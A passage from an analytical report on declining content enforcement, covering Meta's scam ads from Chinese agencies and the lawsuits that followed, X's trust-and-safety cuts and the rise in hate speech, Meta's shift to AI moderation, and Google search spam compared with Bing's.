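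A third possibility is that Meta let in worse agencies, which is itself a way of enforcing less. Meta stopped verifying new Chinese ad agencies in 2023 because of the harm they were causing, then lifted that freeze in 2024 to "unlock" revenue. The newly verified agencies were soon bringing in $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules. That half was less than 1% of Meta's China revenue, so these agencies can account for only a small part of the rise unless they grew a great deal. Stone said Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024.

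The most likely explanation is that Meta caught a smaller share of banned ads after it ended the crackdown. Enforcement would then have decayed while the written rule against scams stayed the same.

It is less clear who decided this, and why. According to a document from late 2024, Meta asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Reuters could not find out what the pivot was or what Zuckerberg had said. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it disbanded but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. Stone also said Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before anyone saw them.

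A temporary team may still be worth keeping. In February 2025, managers wrote that Meta would no longer try to make Chinese ads as clean as those from the rest of the world, and would aim only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone later said Meta dropped the earlier goal to concentrate on the highest-risk harms to users worldwide. This is a real tradeoff if the team's staff and tools could do more good elsewhere. But the documents don't indicate where, and Meta's staff regarded China as the largest single source of the surge in fraud.

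### How protected accounts kept scam ads running

Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of about 10%. When its systems flag an ad from one of these agencies, Meta keeps showing the ad until a person reviews it. This "mistake prevention" is meant to protect honest advertisers from false positives, but the review could take days or never happen. Staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach huge audiences. One agency's website promised clients an "80% lower chance of suspension".

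Horwitz tested these accounts in November 2025. He told several smaller agencies that he wanted to run ads that broke Meta's rules, and they charged him a slightly higher commission. He paid $30 or less per account for access to ad accounts that traced back to Meta's large Chinese partners. His ads, which asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 people and drew more than three dozen inquiries. In an earlier trial without an agency, Meta's systems had quickly shut down his flagged ads. The test was too small to show how common such ads are, but it confirms that the loophole was still open a year after Meta's crackdown. Meta deleted its public directory of partner agencies shortly before Reuters published the story, and said it was reviewing the program.

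Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta hired to study the problem, concluded that would-be abusers saw Meta's enforcement as inconsistent. It described TikTok as stricter and noted that Google required thorough identity checks. These rivals were selling ads in China through similar agencies, so at least some of the abuse on Meta's platforms seems to reflect Meta's own choices.

The clearest example of revenue determining an enforcement decision comes from May 2025. Staff had found 800 Chinese ad accounts that ran $28 million of banned ads in one month, with protected accounts responsible for more than three-quarters of the spending. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts. A colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing a small group of accounts that brought in $2.8 million of the $28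 million, but first wanted to check that the staff responsible for ad growth had no objection. Stone said these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

### What leaked documents can prove

Stone disputed Reuters' interpretation of the documents, but when he answered questions about particular figures, he treated them as Meta's own. The documents are therefore good evidence of what Meta's staff knew and what reasons they gave each other. An employee who tells a colleague that they rejected a penalty because of its "revenue impact" has no obvious reason to invent that motive.

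The documents are weaker evidence about the company as a whole. Reuters saw only some of Meta's documents, and others may correct or contradict them. An internal estimate can be wrong, and a proposal in a strategy paper may never become policy. Some of the documents also reflect well on Meta. In 2024 staff aimed to cut scam ads by as much as half in certain markets, and managers congratulated employees who had reduced scams.

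Most of the leaked figures also describe a single point in time. The 95% threshold, the 500 strikes and the 96% of reports dismissed suggest that enforcement was weak, but it might have been even weaker before. Only the China figures track the same measure during and after a period of stricter enforcement. Finding out whether enforcement weakened elsewhere would require similar figures for other countries and earlier years. Meta presumably has many of these, and a court could order it to hand them over.

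### The lawsuits

The US Virgin Islands sued first, in December 2025. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice, in *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, called its complaint the first attempt by an attorney general to address scams on Meta's platforms. The case also concerns harm to children. Meta has asked the court to dismiss the case, and wants to halt discovery, the stage at which the parties must give each other evidence, until the court rules on dismissal. The judge had not yet ruled on discovery when Simon (2026) reported on the dispute on 1 September 2026, in *Meta Seeks to Halt USVI Discovery Even After $18B Settlement*. That settlement resolved other governments' claims about children, but not the Virgin Islands case.

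The Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a class action in Washington, DC, on 21 April on behalf of Facebook users there. It argues that Meta misled them about its efforts against scams, and seeks damages, the profits it says Meta made illegally and a court order against the practice. In June, Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. Meta's *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) accepts the group's factual allegations as true only for that request, which is normal at this stage and is not an admission.

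Meta argues in the memorandum that users agreed to terms of service that require them to sue in California. It also argues that Section 230, the 1996 liability shield, protects its decisions about which ads to remove, even if it knew that some were fraudulent. Finally, it argues that it never promised perfect enforcement, since it warns on its public pages that its review may miss violations. Meta also points out that the group misquoted its terms, writing that the company "will" take action against violations instead of "may". If the court accepts the Section 230 argument, it won't need to decide how well Meta enforced its rules. The group opposed the request in July, arguing that Section 230 does not give Meta "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026).

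Santa Clara County sued Meta on 11 May 2026 on behalf of everyone in California, under the state's laws against false advertising and unfair business practices. According to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026), the county seeks restitution, damages and an order to stop the practices. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta's Role* (2026), an announcement from one of the county's outside law firms, repeats the estimates of $7 billion a year in revenue and 15 billion scam ads a day. The county took these figures from the documents that Reuters reported on, so its complaint does not independently confirm them.

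On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. Its complaint also cites Reuters. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said the attorney general had refused to discuss how the company protects people in the state. A day before the suit, a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about the privacy of their data. That case was not about scams, but the sum is 25 times the penalties that Meta's staff had expected for scam ads.

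Section 230 may decide several of these cases. Citron and Allen disagreed about whether it covers ads, and Meta has won some private suits by arguing that it does. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a case about fake property ads, though MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* notes that in 2024 a federal appeals court revived a different suit over fake ads.

Meta may be more open to liability for a scam ad if it helped to make it. On the same day in March 2026, a federal judge ruled on two suits over similar Chinese stock scams. He dismissed the claim that Facebook's algorithms had spread the ads, because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for that. The other suit alleged that Facebook's generative AI had helped the advertiser write and polish its ads, and he let it go ahead. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric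 Goldman's blog, reports that the plaintiffs in both cases had lost by June. But other plaintiffs may try the argument about generative AI again. When Horwitz placed his test ads, Meta's software offered him AI-written alternatives, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, alleges that Meta helped to create and refine scam ads as well as distribute them.

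## Did enforcement fall because staff were cut, or because companies chose looser rules?

Meta's rule against scam ads was the same before, during and after the time it had a special China team, so a looser rule probably doesn't explain why banned ads rose once the team was gone. In other cases the cause is harder to identify, because X and Meta both cut staff and relaxed their rules within a year or two, and either change alone would let more abuse through.

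A company that wants to enforce less can rewrite the rule, or keep the rule and raise the action threshold. A company that loses staff may enforce less without wanting to. Each cause should leave different traces:

| | Looser written rule | Higher action threshold | Fewer staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of abuse caught, judged by the old rule | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Share of abuse caught, judged by the current rule | Holds | Falls | Falls |
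| Legitimate posts removed by mistake | Fewer | Fewer | The same or more |
| Time taken to answer user reports | The same or shorter | The same or shorter | Longer |

These signs are only tendencies, since a surge of abuse, for example, can slow replies without any layoffs. Some of them appear in public figures. X replied to user reports more slowly after its layoffs, which suggests lost capacity. Meta's mistaken removals fell sharply in 2025, which suggests a deliberate choice, and Meta had announced one.

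### What X told the Australian regulator

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. In June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, served the company with a legal notice that required it to explain how it dealt with hate. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) sets out the answers, including these worldwide staff numbers:

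| | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Moderators on the company's own payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The number of moderators, including contractors, fell by only 13%, from 2,720 to 2,356. The deepest cut in safety work was to engineers. Its effects may have taken longer to appear, because a classifier keeps running after the engineers who built it leave and only gradually misses more abuse as abusers change tactics.

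The median time to answer a report of hate rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets, and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay mattered most for direct messages, because X had no software to detect hate there and relied entirely on users to report it. Over the 16 months covered by the notice, X identified 18 hateful direct messages.

X also gave figures for reports of hate in Australia. Before the purchase it upheld about 7,400 of 865,000 reports (0.86%), and afterwards about 6,200 of 830,000 (0.75%). eSafety saw no significant difference in how the company treated reports. But the second period was about two months shorter, so reports per day rose by about 23%, while upheld reports per day rose by only 7%. The share upheld fell either because more reports were unfounded or because X had become less willing to uphold them.

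These are X's own figures, and the regulator had difficulty getting them. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, several of X's answers were incorrect, irrelevant or badly incomplete at the deadline, and eSafety formally found that X had not complied with the notice.

X said in its defence that it now prefers to limit the reach of hateful posts rather than delete them. It told eSafety that it had labelled more than 700,000 posts under its hateful conduct policy, that labelled posts got 81% less reach than healthy ones, and that over a third of authors deleted the post once they learned of the restriction. If those figures are right, a count of deleted posts understates X's enforcement. The figures don't measure how many hateful posts X failed to label.

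### Hate speech and bots after the purchase

In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) tracked English-language hate speech on the site from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. They collected posts from five random five-minute windows a day and kept those containing a term from a list of words common in hate speech. They ran these posts through Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is, and discarded any that scored below 0.7 or were highly sexual. Of 100 remaining posts they read, 91 were clearly harmful, compared with 44 out of 100 before the filtering.

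The estimated number of hateful posts rose about 50% after the purchase, from 2,179 a week to 3,246, while posts overall rose 8%. The weekly totals are tiny for such a large site because the method finds only blatant slurs in English. The estimates come from a sample with about 3,000 hateful posts, roughly 40 a week, but the rise was much too large to be chance, and it was still 44% without the worst week.

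Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, but this is harder to interpret because the paper reports the rise in likes on ordinary posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another.

Fewer deletions are unlikely to be the main reason more hate stayed up on Twitter after the purchase. Jiménez-Durán had estimated that Twitter acted on between 3.6% and 9.1% of hateful tweets. Even at the higher figure, 909 of every 1,000 hateful tweets stayed up, so if Twitter had then stopped deleting anything at all, the number staying up would have risen by only 10%. Twitter may have been better at catching blatant slurs than hate in general, but for deletions alone to produce a 50% rise in slurs, it would have had to delete a third of them before the purchase and none afterwards.

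So people were probably posting more hate. Weaker enforcement can cause that too, since users who expect no punishment post more freely and banned users who return start posting again. The timing supports the explanation that users expected less punishment, because the rise began just before Musk took over, when he had publicly promised lighter moderation but had not yet laid off staff. Hickey and colleagues also suggest that users anticipated the change, but they mention another possible cause unrelated to X's policies, the American midterm elections that November.

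X then let banned users return. It told eSafety that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, which the regulator took to mean accounts in Australia. X had banned 194 of these for hateful conduct, and it gave none of the 194 extra scrutiny. Press reports put the worldwide number of reinstated accounts at about 62,000.

X also loosened its written rules in April 2023 by deleting protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260% after the purchase, far more than posts with racist slurs (42%) or homophobic ones (30%). The rule change may explain the larger rise, but so may the boycott of Bud Light, an American beer brand, which began the same month after it ran an advertisement with a transgender influencer. Hickey and colleagues left out the worst week for each kind of slur, but the argument over the advertisement may have lasted longer.

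Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said that combining staff cuts with reinstatements creates ["a bit of a perfect storm"]. She is probably right about the danger, but the combination also makes it impossible to tell how much of the damage the staff cuts did. Amalia Álvarez Benjumea, a researcher at Spain's national research council, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X* (2025) that the study by Hickey and colleagues lacks an adequate comparison group. One example would be a similar platform that went through the same elections and controversies but kept its staff and owner. Hickey and colleagues decline to blame any particular policy.

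Fake accounts are a somewhat better test of whether the staff cuts weakened enforcement, because Musk wanted stricter enforcement against them. In April 2022 he promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". Hickey and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same hashtags in the same order, reposted unusually similar sets of posts, or were active in the same half-hours. Each method found about 4,000 to 5,000 suspicious accounts among 3.1 million, and none found a significant change in how much those accounts posted after the purchase. A bot-detection tool gave higher scores to 100 accounts drawn at random after the purchase than to 100 drawn before it, but the difference was no longer significant when the sampling favored busier accounts.

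On this evidence, X made no measurable progress against bots after losing four-fifths of its safety engineers. Looser rules can't explain this, because X's owner had publicly promised to get rid of bots. Lost capacity can explain it, but so can spammers improving as fast as X did.

### Meta's decision to catch less

Meta chose looser rules, as Zuckerberg announced in January 2025. It ended its American fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations checked posts, and replaced it with notes that users write and rate. It also rewrote its rules on hate speech and set its automated systems to focus on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious violations, it would rely more on users reporting a post before it acted.

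Meta's new written rules allow more than the old ones. Matti Schneide of Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms, compared the old and new versions in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025). Schneide found that Meta had renamed the section "hateful conduct" and removed every mention of the offline violence that online hate might cause. Users may now call gay and transgender people "mentally ill" and refer to women as household objects, according to examples from the advocacy group GLAAD in SPLC's *How Meta’s policy updates could encourage hate and threaten democracy*.

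The change to automated detection got less attention but probably matters more. Bullying still breaks Meta's rules, but Meta now relies more on users to report it. Meta said it would still hide such posts from teenagers without waiting for a report. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* said the detection change "might be the most important change of all". Ocean State Media's *Meta Rolls Back Hate Speech Rules as Zuckerberg Cites ‘Recent Elections’* reported that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who specialised in online harassment, was also more worried about it than about the change to fact-checking.

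Meta argued that it had been deleting too many innocent posts. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Even at two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 legitimate posts. EFF (2025), an American civil liberties group with no stake in Meta's costs, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused all sorts of errors, and cited reports that some of them had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. EFF hoped that Meta would loosen enforcement evenly, and not only on subjects that are contentious in American politics.

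Critics expected much more abuse. Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta could stop enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. That figure comes from analysing Meta's announcement, so it measures how much enforcement might stop, not how much abuse would increase.

By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistaken removals in the United States. By the summer, weekly mistaken removals had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objected that a company makes fewer mistakes when it looks for fewer violations.

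SMEX seems to have a point, judging by Meta's own numbers. The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong. That share went from between one and two in ten in late 2024 to about one in ten later in 2025, so it fell by half at most and may have barely changed. If the same shares hold for the United States, removals there must have fallen by at least half to produce a 75% drop in mistakes.

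Meta reported that the prevalence of most kinds of violation stayed roughly the same in the first quarter of 2025, so users may not have seen much more abuse. This is the best evidence for Meta's side of the argument, because it suggests that many of the removals it stopped making had achieved little. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. However, Meta measures prevalence under its current rules, so a slur it now allows no longer counts as a violation.

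Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the clearest exception:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
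| Second quarter of 2026 | About 0.20% | Events in the world |

Meta attributes the first rise partly to its effort to reduce mistakes, so this is a small case of enforcement weakening by choice. The cause of the later rise is much less clear. The share roughly doubled again by the third quarter, and if Meta is right that new labelling was largely responsible, the early and late figures can't be compared. Meta could make them comparable by having its retrained reviewers relabel the late-2024 samples.

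### Political pressure

Saving money and protecting innocent posts don't fully explain why Meta loosened its rules when it did. In *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*, Ortutay (2025) reported that Zuckerberg named "recent elections" as a catalyst. In his video announcement, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) accused governments and established media of pushing "to censor more and more". Donald Trump, who had long accused the platforms of suppressing conservatives, was to return to the White House two weeks later. Meta also said it would move moderation teams from California to Texas to counter the impression that they shared a liberal Californian bias.

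The American government has since put pressure on the workers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the State Department had told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or online safety, and to consider refusing those who had taken part in what it regards as censorship of Americans. Safety teams at American technology companies employ many people on such visas. This pressure can loosen rules and shrink teams at the same time, which makes the two causes even harder to separate. A company may also enforce less even where enforcement is profitable, because angering a government can do it more harm than losing some users.

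Politics doesn't explain the fraud figures well, though. Few politicians defend scam ads, and Meta kept fraud among its priorities in its January 2025 announcement.

### Can software do the moderators' work?

Staff cuts don't have to weaken enforcement if software does the job at least as well. In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would hand much of its content review to more advanced AI and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) explains that these vendors, such as Accenture, employ many of Meta's moderators. Meta said it would switch to the new systems only where they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and that people would still decide the most serious matters, such as appeals against losing an account and reports to the police. The written rules would stay the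 same.

Meta has a financial incentive to shift content review from people to language models. The shift could save it billions of dollars a year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The models had already taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta planned to raise that to more than 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and says the models are better.

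Meta said that in early tests, its new AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing team had caught, and one of them cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old systems covered about 80 languages. The AI could also stop an account theft by connecting a password change with a login from a new place and a rewritten profile, while a reviewer who saw only the password change might overlook it.

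Meta chose those examples, and the average improvement is more modest. By November 2026 the company said its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations. If both figures hold up, they are still a real improvement, one that moving the threshold alone couldn't produce. For example, if human reviewers found 600 of 1,000 violations and wrongly removed 100 legitimate posts, the AI would find 660 and wrongly remove 87.

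Several Meta employees gave a very different account to Aisha Down of The Guardian in November 2026. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or even two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to employees, the AI struggles with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts that it should leave alone. It also reports that users find it harder to get such mistakes corrected, and that one employee repeatedly tried to contact particular teams about a problem, but they no longer existed.

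Employees who fear for their jobs have a reason to dislike the software, and they see the failures that reach them rather than a random sample. But their account and Meta's figures can both be true. If nine-tenths of mistakes had been in widely spoken languages, and the AI made 20% fewer mistakes in those languages but 50% more in all others, it would make 13% fewer mistakes overall. People who post in the smaller languages would still be much worse off.

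A test of individual decisions also doesn't measure whether anyone answers an appeal, notices a new kind of scam or calls the police. And software tends to fail everywhere at once, while a careless reviewer affects only the cases they handle. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals. Meta's new AI support assistant can reset passwords, and in June 2026 hackers exploited it to get into prominent Instagram accounts, including the dormant page of the Obama White House, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026).

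The Decoder notes that the models also learned from past decisions by human reviewers. They can keep applying those judgments after the reviewers leave, but scammers and bigots change their methods, and people have to label the new examples. If Meta cuts its reviewers too far, the models may get worse over several years without any single test showing a sudden drop.

It is hard to tell how many moderators Meta has lost, because the reported figures are not specific to moderation and its headcount leaves out the contractors who do much of the reviewing. In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff, and moved another 7,000 people into AI roles. The Next Web describes a plan that considered shrinking many teams by up to 60%, though Meta said this applied only to scenarios for certain teams. Zuckerberg cancelled a second wave of cuts planned for November, and in July he admitted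 that AI agents had not improved as quickly as he had expected.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a news report that TikTok also cut hundreds of jobs as it shifted towards AI moderation. In 2025, TikTok announced cuts to its moderation teams in Berlin and London.

### Data that would settle the dispute

Outside researchers would need a random sample of what users saw before and after each change. Reviewers who speak the language would label each post twice, once under the old rule and once under the new one, without knowing its date or whether the company had acted on it. Researchers could then compare the labels with records of what the company removed to see how much of any decline in enforcement came from the rewritten rule. To separate the effect of a higher threshold from that of a smaller staff, they would also need the dates of any threshold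 changes, the number of people working on each kind of abuse, and the time those people took to answer reports.

To test AI moderation, Meta could give the same posts to its models and to human reviewers, and have independent experts judge the posts on which the models and reviewers disagree. It would have to publish the results for each language and type of abuse. Meta is also moving different kinds of content to AI at different times, so researchers could compare the kinds that AI already handles with those that people still review. If wrongful removals and unanswered appeals rise only where AI has taken over, that would support the employees' claim.

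To reliably detect a rise like the one in violent content in early 2025, from 0.06% of views to 0.09%, researchers would need to label about 130,000 views from each period. They could label fewer if they sampled suspicious posts more heavily and corrected for the oversampling. They would also need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it. X ended academic access to its data around September 2023, and Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that a study like the one by Hickey and colleagues is now "basically impossible to conduct".

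## Does market dominance let a search engine enforce less?

In 2020 Google deliberately made its search results worse for about three months and found that global search revenue fell by only 0.66% to 0.99%. It degraded some of the largest parts of its ranking system, including Navboost, which learns from the results people click on, and the part that handles synonyms. The experiment became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) records it as finding of fact 134.

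Google scores its search results in points of "information satisfaction", or IS, with help from paid raters. The experiment lowered the score by one point. Pandu Nayak, a senior search engineer at Google, testified that deleting all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower it by about half a point.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. Courts treat the power to raise prices as a sign of monopoly. Search is free, so Mehta applied the same reasoning to quality, saying that only a monopolist can make its product worse without worrying that customers will leave. He also cited Google's admission that it doesn't consider whether a change to its search engine will send users to specific rivals. He called this direct evidence limited and relied mainly on Google's 89.2% share of American searches and the barriers facing new competitors.

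At one point Mehta wrote that the experiment showed Google "would not lose search revenue" if it significantly reduced quality, which is a stronger claim than his own finding. Google's search advertising revenue was over $146 billion in 2021, so a loss of 0.66% to 0.99% would be about $1.0–1.4 billion a year. Letting quality fall by one point would be profitable only if it saved or earned Google more than that.

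Nayak replied that the loss of traffic might not stay in proportion to the drop in quality. If Google made search much worse, he said, "you might actually lose a lot more traffic". An experiment by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gives his argument some support. In 2016 Mozilla switched some users' default search engine from Google to Bing. Bing still had 42% of their searches on the twelfth day, but later only 20–35%. ICLE's *A Critical Analysis of the Google Search Antitrust Decision*, a white paper that attacks the ruling, cites this as evidence that people use Google because they prefer it and will go to some trouble to switch back.

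But Mozilla's users could see that they had a different search engine. If Google's own results slowly got worse, users would have nothing to compare them with. Three months may also be too short for people to change their habits. And people who don't find an answer may search again and see more ads, so revenue may not fully reflect their dissatisfaction.

Google later published a similar experiment itself. *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025) reports that Google removed European news from the results of 1% of users in eight EU countries. Those users visited Google only slightly less often, and ad revenue didn't change significantly. Google was negotiating with publishers over copyright and wanted to show that news was worth little to it, but the same kind of result counted against it in the antitrust case.

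Neither Google experiment tested abuse enforcement. Removing news or weakening synonym handling makes results less useful, but it doesn't expose anyone to more fraud. The revenue effect of weaker enforcement could be even smaller, since a convincing scam page may look like a good answer to users and raters. It could also be much larger if a scandal damaged trust in all of Google's results. The 2020 figure fits Spence's argument that a monopolist cares about quality only as far as its marginal customers do, but it doesn't show how many of those customers would leave over abuse.

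### The warnings that disappeared

Google used to put a notice above some search results warning that they might not be reliable. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested how often these notices appeared. The researchers gathered 1.4 million search queries that people had shared on social media, many of them in posts urging others to look something up, and ran them all in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

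The warning appeared on 0.021% of searches in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. It seems to have disappeared in August 2024. Google updated its ranking system that month, but the results barely improved, so the update does not seem to have made the warnings unnecessary. The average quality score of the websites in the results, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.782 in the first round to 0.792 in the last. For searches that had carried a warning in both earlier rounds, the average fell from 0.627 in March to 0.619 in September. A search about a conspiracy theory involving parasitic lizards still led to much the same websites but no longer showed a warning.

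Robertson and colleagues conclude that Google may have discontinued the warnings, which would be a surprising decision a few months before an American election.

The practical loss was probably small, because the warnings had never covered many searches. The researchers trained a model to recognise the kind of results that Google warned about, and it flagged 29 to 58 times as many as Google did. By that measure, Google had shown warnings on 2–3% of the searches that needed them. The warnings were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated some searches every few hours in June 2024, an average of 3.2% of those with a warning had lost it by the next round. Anyone who restricted a search to one website never got a warning, even if the site was notorious for false health claims.

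This is enforcement decay only in a loose sense, since an unreliable page doesn't necessarily break Google's rules and a warning doesn't remove it. Robertson and colleagues didn't test Bing, so their study can't link the change to Google's dominance. It does suggest that a dominant search engine can drop a protection without most people noticing.

### Spam on Google and its smaller rivals

If market dominance led search engines to enforce less, Google should let through more spam than Bing. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, compared them on product reviews, which attract spam because a site can earn a commission when a reader follows its link to a shop. They ran 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results, and collected the top 20 results for each search. They did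 this in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

The table sets their findings beside the market shares in Mehta's ruling:

| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of American searches | 89.2% | 5.5% | Under 3% |
| Results with commission links | 29% | 42% | 41% |
| Spam sites among the most common sites | 9% | 23% | 31% |

Google, the dominant search engine, did best. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so this is effectively a comparison of two search engines rather than three. The difference is still large, and it is more impressive if spammers put most of their effort into fooling Google, as seems likely given its share of searches.

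Market dominance may help Google detect abuse. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that data on what users search for and click on improves results, and that Google collects as much of it in 13 months as Bing does in over 17 years. The ruling concerned search quality in general, but the same data should help Google spot pages that people open and immediately leave.

Bevendorff and colleagues thought that search engines and spammers were most likely taking turns gaining ground, rather than either side steadily winning. Google's ranking updates often removed spam sites from the results within two weeks, but some of them later returned. Google's results had slightly less of this spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing started out worse but improved more, and the number of commission links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August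 2023. On all three services, however, the text of the pages became steadily more repetitive, which the researchers take as a sign of falling quality.

In January 2025, Google engineer Pandu Nayak told an expert witness about content farms, large websites full of useless pages that existed only to attract searchers and show them ads. They exploited Google's practice of judging a page partly by how many others linked to it, so Google's engineers had to develop new signals of quality. Google also retires signals that lose their value as the internet changes, according to the US Department of Justice's notes of the conversation, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Google's lawyers were on the call, and Google was resisting demands to share its technology, so it had a reason to stress how much work ranking takes. But the account agrees with what Bevendorff and colleagues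 measured.

Enforcement can weaken even while a search engine is in an arms race with spammers. A search engine that keeps running its old filters will catch a smaller share of spam every year, even if it cuts no jobs or rules. The same happens if it improves the filters but invests less than spammers do. Search results alone don't show whether Google could have afforded to do more.

Some evidence favours Bing. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) examines a trick that lets sellers of illegal goods and services get their adverts into search results by exploiting the reputation of respectable websites. The researchers collected these adverts in November 2022 and again a year later:

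| | November 2022 | November 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts found on Google | 6,917,708 | 5,112,992 | −26% |
| Adverts found on Bing | 458,710 | 672 | −99.9% |
| Different seller contacts found on Google | 20,224 | 31,981 | +58% |

Bing almost eliminated the problem, while Google still had millions of these adverts, from more sellers than before. The researchers' software counted the adverts it found, not their share of all results, so we can't calculate a rate of enforcement from these figures. But they suggest that a search engine with a far smaller share of searches could solve a problem that Google had not.

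Bing also did better in *The enshittification of online search?* (2025), which ran 1,467 questions about the programming language Python in October 2023. The average position of Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, was 1.9 in Bing's results and 2.8 in Google's. This comparison measures usefulness at only one point in time, and it depends on Stack Overflow having the best answers. Researchers lack reliable measurements of search quality over time, according to the paper.

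The spammers have since also targeted AI answer engines, which search the web and write a reply. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network that plants content for these systems. Older search spam had to get a person to visit a page, but an answer engine can pass on the page's content to someone who never visits it.

Measuring Google's performance from outside has also become harder. Researchers usually collect results with automated searches, as companies that track websites' rankings do. According to trade press reports cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026), Google has been replacing some of the real results with forums and social media sites for suspected rank trackers since September 2026. One tracking company, Ahrefs, estimated that this affected 5% to 20% of pages, depending on the provider. A researcher who didn't know about this could easily mistake the altered results for a change in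 how Google treats spam.

### When strict enforcement is the complaint

European publishers have accused Google of enforcing a spam rule too strictly. Google's policy on "site reputation abuse" targets pages that rank well mainly because they are on a respected website, such as another company's discount codes on a newspaper's site. Google can push such pages down in its results. The publishers complained that the policy systematically disadvantaged them, reduced their advertising revenue and distorted competition.

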